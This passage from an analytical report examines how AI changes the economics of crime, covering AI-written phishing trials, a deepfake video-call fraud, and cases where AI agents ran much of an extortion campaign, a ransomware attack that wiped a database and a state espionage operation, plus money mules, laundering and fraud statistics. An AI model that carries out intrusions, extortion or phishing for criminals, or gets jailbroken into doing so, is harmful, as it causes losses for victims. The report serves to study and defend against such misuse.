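| Clicks on an AI email written for one person | 54% | 10% |
| Clicks on an AI email with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Cost of an AI email | 4 cents | 3 cents |

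The university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates in the last column. Czybik and colleagues also used small models on their own hardware because they assumed an attacker would want to avoid leaving records with an AI company. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers, so a less cautious attacker could probably exceed 10%.

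Whether a criminal should use the AI or the expert depends on what a click is worth. Suppose the criminal has a list of 100 people and can hire the expert for $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations. The AI gets 10 clicks for $3 and the expert gets 24 for $64, so the 14 extra clicks cost $61, or a little over $4 each. That may be too much for someone who phishes ordinary people. It's negligible for someone who wants to get into a bank, so the expert is the obvious choice for them as long as the gap in click rates lasts. At American wages, each extra click costs about $28, which is still tiny compared with the value of a rich target.

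AI may not have closed that gap as quickly as Heiding's results suggest. In an earlier trial by Heiding with 112 people, emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44% and emails by humans up to 79%, according to Czybik and colleagues. In the later trial, both rates were 54%. Most of the change came from the human rate, which fell 25 points while the AI rate rose 10. The human rate may have fallen because the humans wrote a different kind of email to different people.

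Czybik and colleagues also found that the people with the most information online clicked on AI emails only about half as often as everyone else. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it vaguely and lose the details that make an email convincing. This makes it harder to automate attacks on executives, who often have long public profiles.

### What a click is worth

These trials ended when a person clicked, because the researchers couldn't ethically steal anything. A person who clicks may then close the page, and even someone who enters a password may have an account that also requires a code from a phone.

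For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least once. The paper calls these people "compromised", but none of them lost anything. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers about a recent real scam in which the bank prevented a loss by declining the transaction.

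Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits from phishing anyway. In simplified form, their model is

income per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × size of the payment

With a 54% chance of a click, a 2.35% chance that a click leads to a payment and an average payment of $136, each email earns about $1.73. The 2.35% is the typical share of clicks that lead to a sale in legitimate marketing. No one knows the figure for phishing. Marketing rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries, and with those rates in the model, the hourly profit of an automated phisher in Russia ranges from $18 to $339. The paper's claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable also depends on the 2.35% guess.

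The model also counts half an hour of the human experts' time for every email, even though they sent the same email to the whole group. If we spread that half-hour over 25 people, the experts go from losing $2 an hour to making about $81, not far below the AI's $95. AI would pull further ahead in a larger, more varied group, where one email wouldn't work on everybody. But the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which could be most of the work.

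The trials are good evidence that AI has made the first step of a targeted attack very cheap. They don't show how many more companies lose money as a result, so we have to look at real attacks for that.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video call that appeared to include the officer and several colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

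The scammers used AI to create the faces and voices from YouTube videos. People had to do the rest, including working out which employee could move that much money, inventing a reason for secrecy, and having bank accounts ready. The South China Morning Post reports that the money went to just five accounts, an average of about $5 million each, so the group must have had much better accounts than those an ordinary money mule rents out. Police had arrested no one by early February.

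Arup's information chief, Rob Greig, stresses in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the criminals didn't compromise any of the firm's systems, and calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". The fake call seems to have overcome the doubts of one person with access to a lot of money, but it probably didn't create a new kind of crime, since fraudsters were already posing as managers by email. The call is an example of efficacy uplift, and probably saved the criminals little or no labour.

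### Extortion with AI agents

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, describes the AI as running nearly the whole operation. Anthropic said the agent helped break into networks, choose which data to take, work out how much each victim could afford and write the threats. The criminal directed it and made the demands, which ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

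These figures are demands, and neither company says how much the victims paid. The number of victims is still impressive, because attacking each one would normally take a team some time. Setting a ransom is easier to hand over to AI than it looked earlier. The right amount is hard to check, but a bad first demand hurts an extortionist less than it seems, because the two sides usually negotiate and the victim will object if the figure is too high.

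*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes groups that use AI to find leverage over their victims and extract more money. The leading example is FulcrumSec, a data-extortion group that began operating around September 2025. Its approach is close to the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues tested on the Enron emails a few months earlier. Using AI this way makes each break-in more valuable without increasing the number of break-ins, so it would not show up in a count of attacks.

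In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described the case that drew the most attention, which it called the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had run from start to finish. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. According to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), the agent broke in, stole passwords and wiped a company's database with no human entering commands.

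Sysdig gave CyberScoop a more modest account of the agent's independence. A person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it hadn't found during the attack, so someone had probably stolen the password earlier. AI did the technical work between the break-in and the damage, which is a lot of what a ransomware specialist gets paid for. It didn't plan the attack, and it may not have carried out the most valuable theft, that of the password.

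The agent couldn't collect the money either. The victim had no way to meet the ransom note's demands, and TRM Labs points out that the agent had none of the arrangements for negotiation and payment that human gangs set up. Future victims also have good reason not to pay a gang that can't restore their files. The attack failed to make money, but the victim still lost its database. An incompetent criminal with a capable agent can therefore do plenty of damage without earning anything, and estimates based on criminals' income would leave that damage out.

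The attacker returned later that month. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an incident summary written partly by AI, describes new software that encrypted a victim's AI models and training data. These are expensive to recreate, so the attacker may have targeted them because a victim would pay to get them back. The summary calls JadePuffer itself an autonomous AI agent, which is misleading given what Sysdig found about the person behind the first attack.

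### Spies and false employees

A spy agency's use of AI in an attack shows what AI can do for people with plenty of skill and time. The same attack may not be worthwhile for a gang, because governments will pay for attacks that never earn money.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps. The group got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check what it found.

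Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% described the share of operations that the AI carried out. An agent can carry out thousands of small operations in the time a person takes to make one decision, so the estimate doesn't imply that the same team could have handled five to ten times as many targets, as an equivalent cut in hours of labour would. Sceptics also complained that Anthropic hadn't published technical traces that other defenders could use to check the story. Others noted that the attackers relied on common hacking tools, many of which already automate parts of an attack. The AI may therefore have done 80–90% of the work but added much less to what the group could have done with ordinary software. Even so, this is the clearest case of AI helping existing experts do more.

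North Korea's fake employees are harder to classify because they work for a state but their aim is money. They apply for remote IT jobs at foreign companies under invented or stolen identities. TRM Labs reports that they use AI to touch up stolen photographs and to change their faces in video interviews. Some later steal from the companies that hired them.

Anthropic's August 2025 report added that some of these workers could barely write code or professional English without help. They used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job. North Korea previously had to train such people for years, so AI relieved a shortage of skilled labour. This is good evidence that AI can bring new people into difficult work. However, these workers had an organisation to supply identities and move their wages, which a beginner on a hacking forum doesn't have.

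The scheme also lets attackers get access by applying for a job instead of breaking in. Even a company that has spent heavily on keeping intruders out may give a laptop and a password to an attacker it has hired. Conversation, ordinary programming and a convincing face all help with this attack, and a model could be good at all three without being able to find security flaws.

### What Mythos Preview changed

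Most of these cases involved models that are now old. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking abilities, gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. An attacker has to find a security flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June on how well Mythos does both.

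Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen tests into one score and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). If the trend continued, other leading models would have caught up around November 2026, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start of some months by holding the model back.

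It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so companies were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

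Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain may be fewer false alarms and more accurate judgments of which flaws are serious. In the browser experiment by Carlini and colleagues, checking the reported flaws by hand could have cost far more than the AI. A model that can build a working exploit does most of that checking itself. Skilled people then spend less time on each program, so a criminal can search many more programs with the same staff.

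Breaking into a company takes more than one exploit, because the attacker has to get from one computer to another without anyone noticing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation that no other model had finished, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. According to Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could do the same to a well-defended system. Three successes in ten is excellent in a laboratory, where a failure only wastes computing time, but in a real network any of the seven failures might alert the defenders.

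People who work in security were often calmer than governments about Anthropic's Mythos model. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but thought the alarm went well beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct these models and check their results. Both articles date from May, and newer models may need less checking. As long as results need checking, skilled users should get more out of the models than beginners, because they can tell which results are worth following up.

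### A record number of cryptocurrency hacks

If AI has made it easier to find and exploit flaws, the effect would probably appear in cryptocurrency. Much of the money sits in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds automatically. Anyone can read their code, and a thief who finds a flaw can take the money directly. TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and says AI helped drive the increase.

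TRM, which sells tools for tracing stolen cryptocurrency, has published slightly different figures for the same six months. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, published a month earlier, gives a count of 207 hacks. Other companies' counts vary much more. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* reports that Blockaid found 212 hacks and losses of more than $1.1 billion. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* reports that Quill Audits counted only 87 hacks, all in decentralised finance, but still put the losses at $935 million. Most hacks are small, so the companies roughly agree on the total losses even though their counts differ widely.

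TRM's two reports also explain the increase differently. The July report attributes it to the growing number of smart contracts and other targets, and never mentions AI. Growth in targets could explain the whole increase. Suppose there were 10,000 projects worth attacking in early 2025 and 25,000 a year later. If thieves hacked 0.83% of them each time, the number of hacks would rise from 83 to about 207 without any help from AI. The August report argues that language models make it easier to understand contracts and adapt known attacks to new targets. This is plausible, but TRM doesn't say how many hackers used AI, so we can't tell how much of the increase AI explains.

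We can at least put an upper limit on the losses from AI-assisted attacks on smart contracts. In the July figures, thefts of passwords, digital keys and the like made up about 15% of hacks but 76% of the $972 million in losses. Subtracting those and a $24 million theft by physical threats leaves at most about $210 million for the 125 attacks on smart contracts. If AI helped with every one of those attacks, the AI-assisted ones would still account for little more than a fifth of total losses.

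Most of the rest came from two thefts in April, totaling $577 million, that TRM links to North Korea. In May, TRM said the thieves appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design their attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). By August, TRM was more cautious, saying that both thefts began with deceiving people and that no one had shown that AI wrote the code behind the year's largest thefts. AI may have helped with the deception, but TRM doesn't estimate how much.

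Total losses fell by more than half from $2.3 billion a year earlier, mainly because 2025 included a single $1.5 billion theft. Without that theft and the two in April, the average loss still drops from almost $10 million to about $2 million. More victims and smaller losses could mean that AI is making the middle of the market profitable, or that there are more small projects to rob. A better test would count attacks on a fixed set of contracts that have been online for years. A sudden rise in those attacks would be much harder to explain without AI, because the number of targets wouldn't have grown.

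### More reach or new people?

In the espionage case and the extortion of 17 organisations, AI seems to have extended the attackers' reach by letting a person or a small team work on many victims at once. The spies were already experts, but Anthropic's account is less clear about how skilled the extortionist was. At Arup, AI made a well-prepared fraud more convincing. The North Korean workers are the best example of new people doing skilled work, but they depended on a state to organise it.

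JadePuffer could belong in either group. Sysdig argues that the barrier to a full ransomware attack is now the cost of running an agent rather than skill. But the person behind the attack could set up servers and had an administrator's password, which suggests either some experience or enough money to buy access from a seller. The attacker also forgot to make payment possible, a mistake that an experienced extortionist is unlikely to make.

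Figures for ransomware as a whole are also inconclusive. The number of active groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, and TRM Labs suggests that AI tools may be one reason. But groups also split up and change their names, so more groups may not mean more people. Total payments were flat or slightly down, so if many beginners did join, they didn't bring in extra money overall. TRM also mentions a ransomware kit that its seller developed with AI and offered for $400 to $1,200. Beginners could already rent ransomware, so a cheap kit widens access only if its buyers could not have afforded or found the older services.

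AI can add a lot of harm by helping existing criminals attack more targets, even if no one new joins in. In an invented example, 50 expert groups each attack 10 companies a year and succeed against two, for a total of 100 successful attacks. If AI lets each group attack 30 companies at the same success rate, there are 200 more successful attacks. Beginners would add as many if 10,000 of them each made one attempt and 2% succeeded. They would also need to find someone to launder the money, whereas the experts already know people who do.

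If experts are attacking more victims, investigators should eventually link more attacks to familiar groups, whereas if newcomers are succeeding, more attacks should come from people with no known history of attacks. CyberScoop reports that JadePuffer has no known connection to any established group, which seems to favour the newcomer explanation. But an expert who leaves the work to an AI agent may no longer show the habits investigators use to recognise a group.

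## Which criminal jobs does AI leave to people?

The agent in the JadePuffer attack could wipe a company's database but had no way to collect a ransom. Other criminals who use AI have a milder version of the same problem. They can deceive more people than before, but someone still has to receive the money, launder it and hand over the gang's share. How much more they can steal depends partly on whether they can get more of this work done too.

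### What limits a growing crime

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and describe six stages that decide how far a crime grows. The first is preconditions, such as the spread of online banking. Newcomers then face barriers to entry, such as learning to build a fake bank website. Those who overcome these look for ways to scale up, and run into bottlenecks. Weak defence lets them keep growing anyway, until saturation sets in, as it did for the forum members who filled the web with AI-written pages.

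AI mostly makes it easier to enter criminal work and to scale it up. It may also help with the bottlenecks it can't automate, because a gang that spends less on chat operators has more to spend on those jobs. The savings matter because, as Light Blue Touchpaper points out, a gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for growth out of profits.

The table follows a fake-investment scam from the first message to the spent money. The last column is a rough judgement.

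| Step | What limits growth | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting strangers | Phone numbers and accounts, which platforms keep closing | A lot with messages, less with accounts |
| Building trust | Hours of conversation | A lot |
| Getting a large payment | Skilled closers, checks by the victim's bank | Somewhat |
| Receiving the money | Accounts that can take it | Somewhat, mainly with recruiting mules |
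| Laundering | Launderers who won't keep the money, companies that can freeze it | A little |
| Dividing and spending it | Trust between partners, protection from the police | Hardly at all |

The number of people in each job doesn't reliably show which job limits the operation. About 87% of the staff in the Myanmar compound worked on the conversations, but a shortage of three people who can move money could hold back the other 297.

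Closers, who get victims to make the large payments, will probably keep their jobs until AI does the work better. Even then, the scam would need an account to receive the money.

### Why stolen passwords were so cheap

Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), explained why mules, rather than stolen passwords, limit bank theft. They started from a US rule that caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reports it promptly. If a password were enough to make untraceable, irreversible transfers, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a secret second account, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks couldn't afford to allow that, so they must be able to trace or reverse most transfers that need only a password, including those made by a thief who has stolen it.

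A thief uses a mule to turn a transfer that can be reversed into one that can't. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example in which a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 and wires the other $8,100 abroad, in person and with a signature, so nobody can reverse it. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief ends up with $8,100, and the mule is $8,100 in debt. If the mule can't pay, a bank takes the loss.

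The prices of stolen passwords fit this explanation. Sellers asked for 5% of the account balance or less, which makes little sense if emptying the account is easy. Thieves also seemed to choose targets by how easily they could move money out. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. The four largest US investment firms, which together managed almost $5 trillion, attracted less than 1% of attacks.

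Florêncio and Herley had themselves proposed another possible explanation for the low prices, which is that so many sellers on these markets were cheats that buyers wouldn't pay much for anything. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses. That doesn't show that mules were plentiful. In five business thefts that Krebs documented, banks reversed or blocked about $4 million of the $5 million stolen, so the thieves lost most of the money even though they had access to the accounts.

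The argument is weaker for scams in which victims send the money themselves. The US refund rule covers unauthorised transfers, and someone in the middle of a romance-baiting scam may not complain for weeks. The gang still needs accounts to receive the payments, but each one may last much longer.

### More victims, same mules

Suppose a gang deceives 100 people a week. Half would pay $1,000 each and the other half $3,000. Its mules can move 100 payments a week. The gang then starts using AI and deceives more people.

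| People deceived per week | Payments mules can move | Whom the gang collects from | Weekly takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Everyone | $200,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 people at random | $200,000 |
| 200 | 100 | The 100 richer people | $300,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 of the 200 richer people | $300,000 |
| 200 | 200 | Everyone | $400,000 |

If the gang takes payments as they come, deceiving twice as many people earns it nothing more until it finds more mules. If it picks the richer half, it takes 50% more with the mules it already has. Doubling the number again helps only if the gang can find even richer people. Florêncio and Herley expected thieves to choose among stolen accounts this way, emptying only the best ones.

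A shortage of money mules could therefore shift mass crime towards richer victims, even if AI is equally good at writing to everyone. The average loss would then rise, with little increase in the number of victims.

The example also suggests using the price of moving money to check whether mules are the limit. In the first row, being able to move one more payment is worth nothing to the gang, because it has already collected from everybody. In the third row it is worth $1,000, and in the fourth $3,000. If AI is producing more willing victims than gangs can collect from, the price of moving money should be rising.

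### What a mule costs

Recent prices are too patchy to show a rise or a fall. Ynet's *‘Work from home, no experience needed’* describes a mule who receives 20,000 shekels (about $6,600) and keeps 1,000, or 5%. The Global Anti-Scam Organization says people who rent out accounts for gambling money earn about $125 to $375 a month, and those accounts can last up to two years. Scammers tend to buy accounts outright and use them once. A 5% commission is only weak evidence that mules are plentiful, because many mules think they have an ordinary job and don't know they could ask for more. The fees launderers charge gangs would be a better indicator of whether mules are scarce.

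The amount each mule can move also varies widely. Krebs estimated around 2010 that a mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang, and that most handled a single transfer. In April 2025, a court in Sydney jailed a woman who had rented 10 accounts to a money laundering syndicate. According to the Australian Federal Police, the syndicate moved 3.8 million Australian dollars through them, an average of 380,000 per account. A gang that learns to keep accounts open longer can move more money without recruiting more mules.

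Other gangs replace accounts quickly. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking*, a report for the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026), describes a Chinese case where a gang used accounts in batches and switched to new ones within days. The gang first sent small test payments to see whether the bank had frozen an account, then moved the victims' money on within minutes. Software can easily send test payments, but the gang still needed a steady supply of accounts.

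AI can help supply mules, because recruiting them is often itself a scam. The recruiter advertises a job as a "clearing agent" or "account manager" and has to win the applicant's trust. A chatbot that can befriend scam victims can presumably do this too. Ifrim (2026), writing for the payments publication The Paypers, reports that automated systems, including AI-driven bots, now do some of this recruiting.

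Managing mules also takes judgement. A mule who receives too much at once may keep it, and the bank may notice if money moves through the account too fast. If the gang is too cautious, somebody discovers the fraud before much money has gone through. AI could help the gang make these decisions, so the shortage of mules should ease somewhat. It won't disappear, because each new mule needs a usable bank account and soon loses it.

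### Trusting other criminals

A gang that hires money mules or a launderer hands its money to other criminals. *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, examines how criminals work together when they can't advertise freely or take disputes to court.

*The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) draws on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries. Most of the criminals' ways of deciding whom to trust were ordinary, such as going back to people who had treated them well and asking friends for recommendations. Forums helped thousands of strangers judge each other by keeping records, publishing reviews and damaging the reputations of cheats. Elite forums commonly required two members to vouch for a newcomer, and some made those members repay anyone the newcomer robbed.

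Trade between cybercriminals grew after forums replaced chat rooms, which kept no record of who had cheated whom. Trade suffered when an undercover FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading forum at the time, and helped shut it down. Experienced criminals retreated into smaller groups. Lusthaus takes this as a sign that a lack of trust limits the size of the industry.

Some criminals avoid the problem by working with people they know in person. Gambetta writes that for someone who must stay hidden, "just showing one's face is itself like giving a hostage", because the other person could identify them to the police. An AI agent can't be jailed, so its promise is only as reliable as its owner's. AI also makes it easier to fake reviews, long friendly chat histories and moving faces. If criminals learn to distrust these signs, they may do more of their serious business with people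 they have met. There isn't much evidence of this yet, although forum users saw more scams against one another in 2026.

AI could do some of the work of settling disputes, such as reading a chat log and suggesting who is right. But the loser accepts a decision because the forum can expel them or take their money. On large Chinese-language "guarantee" marketplaces on the messaging app Telegram, merchants leave a deposit that the marketplace can use to compensate customers they cheat. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, puts transactions on the largest, Huione Guarantee, at $31 billion or more between 2021 and 2025. A gang with no contacts can now find a launderer through such a marketplace, and the deposit partly makes up for the lack of trust between them.

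### Bribes, guards and recruiters

Corrupt officials can protect a scam compound from raids and help it get building permits. In July 2026, McPherson reported for Reuters that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had called corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region. In the survey by Andriyanto and colleagues, seven of the 17 governments that replied said corrupt or complicit local authorities helped scam centres operate. Some governments may be reluctant to admit this, so the real share could be higher. A chatbot can write to an official, but the official needs to know who is offering the bribe and whether that person will keep quiet.

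Recruiting captives also still involves many people. In one Taiwanese case, a recruiter earned $3,000 to $8,000 in cryptocurrency for each person sent to Myanmar, with higher payments for younger people. In a set of Indian cases, 73% of victims were recruited through personal contacts. A charity told researchers that scam centres were increasingly using human recruiters in workers' home countries. AI can write convincing job adverts, but someone about to move abroad may be more willing to believe a friend.

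Compounds also need people to drive, guard and beat the captives. AI can't do these jobs, but it would make many of them unnecessary if it replaced the captives. Burglary and armed robbery would still need people, because the physical work is the crime itself. AI can do little more than help thieves choose whom to rob.

### How far the limits are weakening

Cryptocurrency weakens the limit on mules most directly. If a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the gang, no bank can reverse the transfer and no mule has to receive it. The gang may still need mules later to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion of it in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Some of the increase may come from better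 tracing.

Gangs can now also buy laundering as a service. Chainalysis attributes $16.1 billion of the 2025 total to Chinese-language laundering networks, which it traced through almost 1,800 active wallets. That figure is very uncertain, since the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* cites a TRM Labs estimate of more than $100 billion for the same kind of network. Both estimates imply a large industry, but they differ too much for anyone to work out its spare capacity.

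"Black U" services, which launder tainted cryptocurrency, reached $1 billion in 236 days, while mule networks and currency dealers took longer, according to the Union of Arab Banks' *Chinese-Language Money Laundering Networks Processed $16.1B in Illicit Crypto*. This is consistent with people being harder to recruit than wallets are to create. Renting mules from a service helps a small gang get started, but unless the service recruits more mules, other gangs have fewer to use.

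AI-made identity documents could let criminals open accounts without a mule. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley thought opening accounts without one would be slow and risky, partly because a new customer had to visit a branch that had a camera. Many banks now open accounts online. Sellers on Telegram and criminal forums advertise verified accounts, forged documents and invented identities, according to the security company KELA and VPN Central's *Telegram channels are turning verified bank and fintech accounts into money mule marketplaces*. But Resistant AI's *Money Muling 2.0* says a verified account sells for much more than the documents alone. If a fake passport were enough to open an account, the account and the documents should cost about the same. The difference suggests that getting past the bank's checks is still hard, although Resistant AI sells such checks and has an interest in saying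 so.

AI agents that make payments probably matter less so far. McPherson reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime expects gangs to use agents to launder money. An agent could spread money across hundreds of accounts day and night and react when a bank freezes one. But the Chinese gang was already moving money within minutes, so more speed would have helped it little, and an agent would still need the hundreds of accounts.

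### What banks and platforms can do

A bank doesn't need to know whether AI wrote a scammer's messages to stop the payment. This is useful for scams that look like friendly conversation, which moderation tools failed to recognise. In simplified form,

completed payments = people deceived × share of payments that get through

If AI doubles the number of people deceived, banks can cancel the effect by halving the share of payments that get through. Suppose gangs deceive 100 people a week and banks stop 20% of the payments, so 80 get through. If gangs start deceiving 200 people, banks have to stop 60% to keep the number at 80. Banks that were already stopping 90% would have to reach 95%. That smaller increase may be harder to achieve, since the remaining frauds are probably the best disguised.

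Limits on the size of payments would reduce what a gang gains by choosing richer victims. In the earlier example, the gang takes $300,000 from the 100 richer people. A limit of $2,000 per payment would cut that to $200,000, which is what the gang made before it had AI.

Fraud checks mostly inconvenience honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A check that stops 60% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments would hold up 60 frauds and 999 honest payments. Banks can tolerate more of these mistakes on large payments to new recipients than on everyday shopping.

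Banks also have to act fast. RUSI's *Following the Fraud* found that money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes. Victims usually complain much later, yet 82% of the governments surveyed by Andriyanto and colleagues said victims' complaints had led to investigations of scam centres, while 59% said the same of banks' reports of suspicious transactions. A short delay on risky payments would give the victim time to reconsider and the sending and receiving banks time to compare what they know. Smaller payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges need to take part, or mules will use them instead.

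Criminals have already moved in response to controls. They used large cryptocurrency exchanges less as the Chinese-language networks grew, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese language networks dominate 82b illicit fund laundering*. When Telegram banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels in May 2025, Huione's merchants went to Tudou, a related market that handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026. Xinbi, a rival, lost its channels at the same time but opened new ones, and it now handles $35 million a day, or almost $13 billion a year. Huione averaged about $8 billion a year over its lifetime, though it was probably much busier towards the end.

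Telegram has since decided to allow guarantee markets, arguing that they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. The RUSI commentary recommends that governments require Telegram to close the markets, and require Tether, which issues the digital currency they use, to freeze the wallets involved. Criminals could switch to another app or currency, but that would be a bigger change than Huione's merchants had to make when they moved to Tudou, where they kept using Telegram and Tether.

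## Do fraud statistics show which crimes AI has increased?

If AI has made some crimes more common or more profitable, official fraud figures should eventually show it. Reported losses in the US rose by about a quarter in 2025. But they were already rising fast before chatbots came out, and the FBI only began recording mentions of AI in 2025.

### What to look for

If mass crime grows, it should add many small losses, which would raise the number of cases and lower the average loss. If targeted crime grows, it should add a few very large losses and raise the average loss.

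Suppose 1,000 people lose an average of $10,000 in a year. If mass crime adds 1,000 victims who lose $1,000 each, the number of cases doubles and the average loss drops to $5,500. If targeted crime instead adds ten victims who lose $1 million each, the number of cases rises by only 1% but the average loss almost doubles. Crime in the middle might add 500 victims who lose $5,000 each, which would raise the number of cases by half and lower the average loss to about $8,300. This test therefore doesn't clearly separate mass crime from crime in the middle, since both raise the number of cases and lower the average loss.

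The test can also mislead. A shortage of money mules can raise the average loss from mass crime, as explained earlier. A ransomware group that switches to smaller companies lowers the average loss, even if it puts as much work into each attack as before.

### The FBI's complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people and businesses. Dividing losses by complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these averages:

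| Crime | Complaints 2023 | Complaints 2024 | Complaints 2025 | Average loss 2023 | Average loss 2024 | Average loss 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and similar scams | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 | $24,600 | $40,700 | $44,700 |
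| Posing as the government | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $23,400 | $24,600 |
| Phishing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $129,200 | $123,000 |
| Company data breaches | 3,727 | 3,204 | 3,963 | $143,400 | $113,900 | $109,800 |
| Ransomware | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 | $21,100 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

Investment fraud causes the largest losses and includes most romance-baiting. In 2024, complaints about it rose by 21% and the average loss rose by 19%. In 2025, complaints rose by 52% and the average loss fell by 14%. The 2025 pattern is closer to what growth in mass crime or the middle would produce.

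The average loss from investment fraud fell overall in 2025, but it rose among people aged 60 and over. Their complaints rose by 79% and their average loss by 7%, to about $208,000. Among everyone else, including people who gave no age, complaints rose by 46% and the average loss fell by 26%, to $91,500. Older people accounted for about four-fifths of the increase in total investment fraud losses. Gangs may be choosing older people because they have more savings, or older people may have become more willing to report fraud.

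Figures for the two crimes that mostly hit companies give little support to the prediction that targeted crime would grow first. Between 2023 and 2025, the average loss fell by 10% for business email compromise and by 23% for data breaches, while complaints rose slightly. Attackers may be reaching smaller companies, which would fit the argument about the middle. But the figures include only a few thousand data breaches a year, so a handful of very large ones can change the average a lot. The figures also end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

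The ransomware figures are too incomplete to use. The FBI doesn't count lost business, wages or repair costs, and some companies report an attack without saying how much they lost.

The phishing figures are harder to explain. Complaints fell by 36%, though they should have risen if AI had greatly increased the number of phishing messages. The average loss rose 18-fold over the same period. The 2023 average was $63, which suggests that most people who complained that year had lost nothing. The average may therefore have risen because a larger share of the people who complain have now lost money, even if phishers don't steal more from each victim.

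### Other counts disagree

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a larger database. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the agency received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. That is 27% more than the $12.5 billion lost in 2024. The database includes some of the FBI's complaints, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

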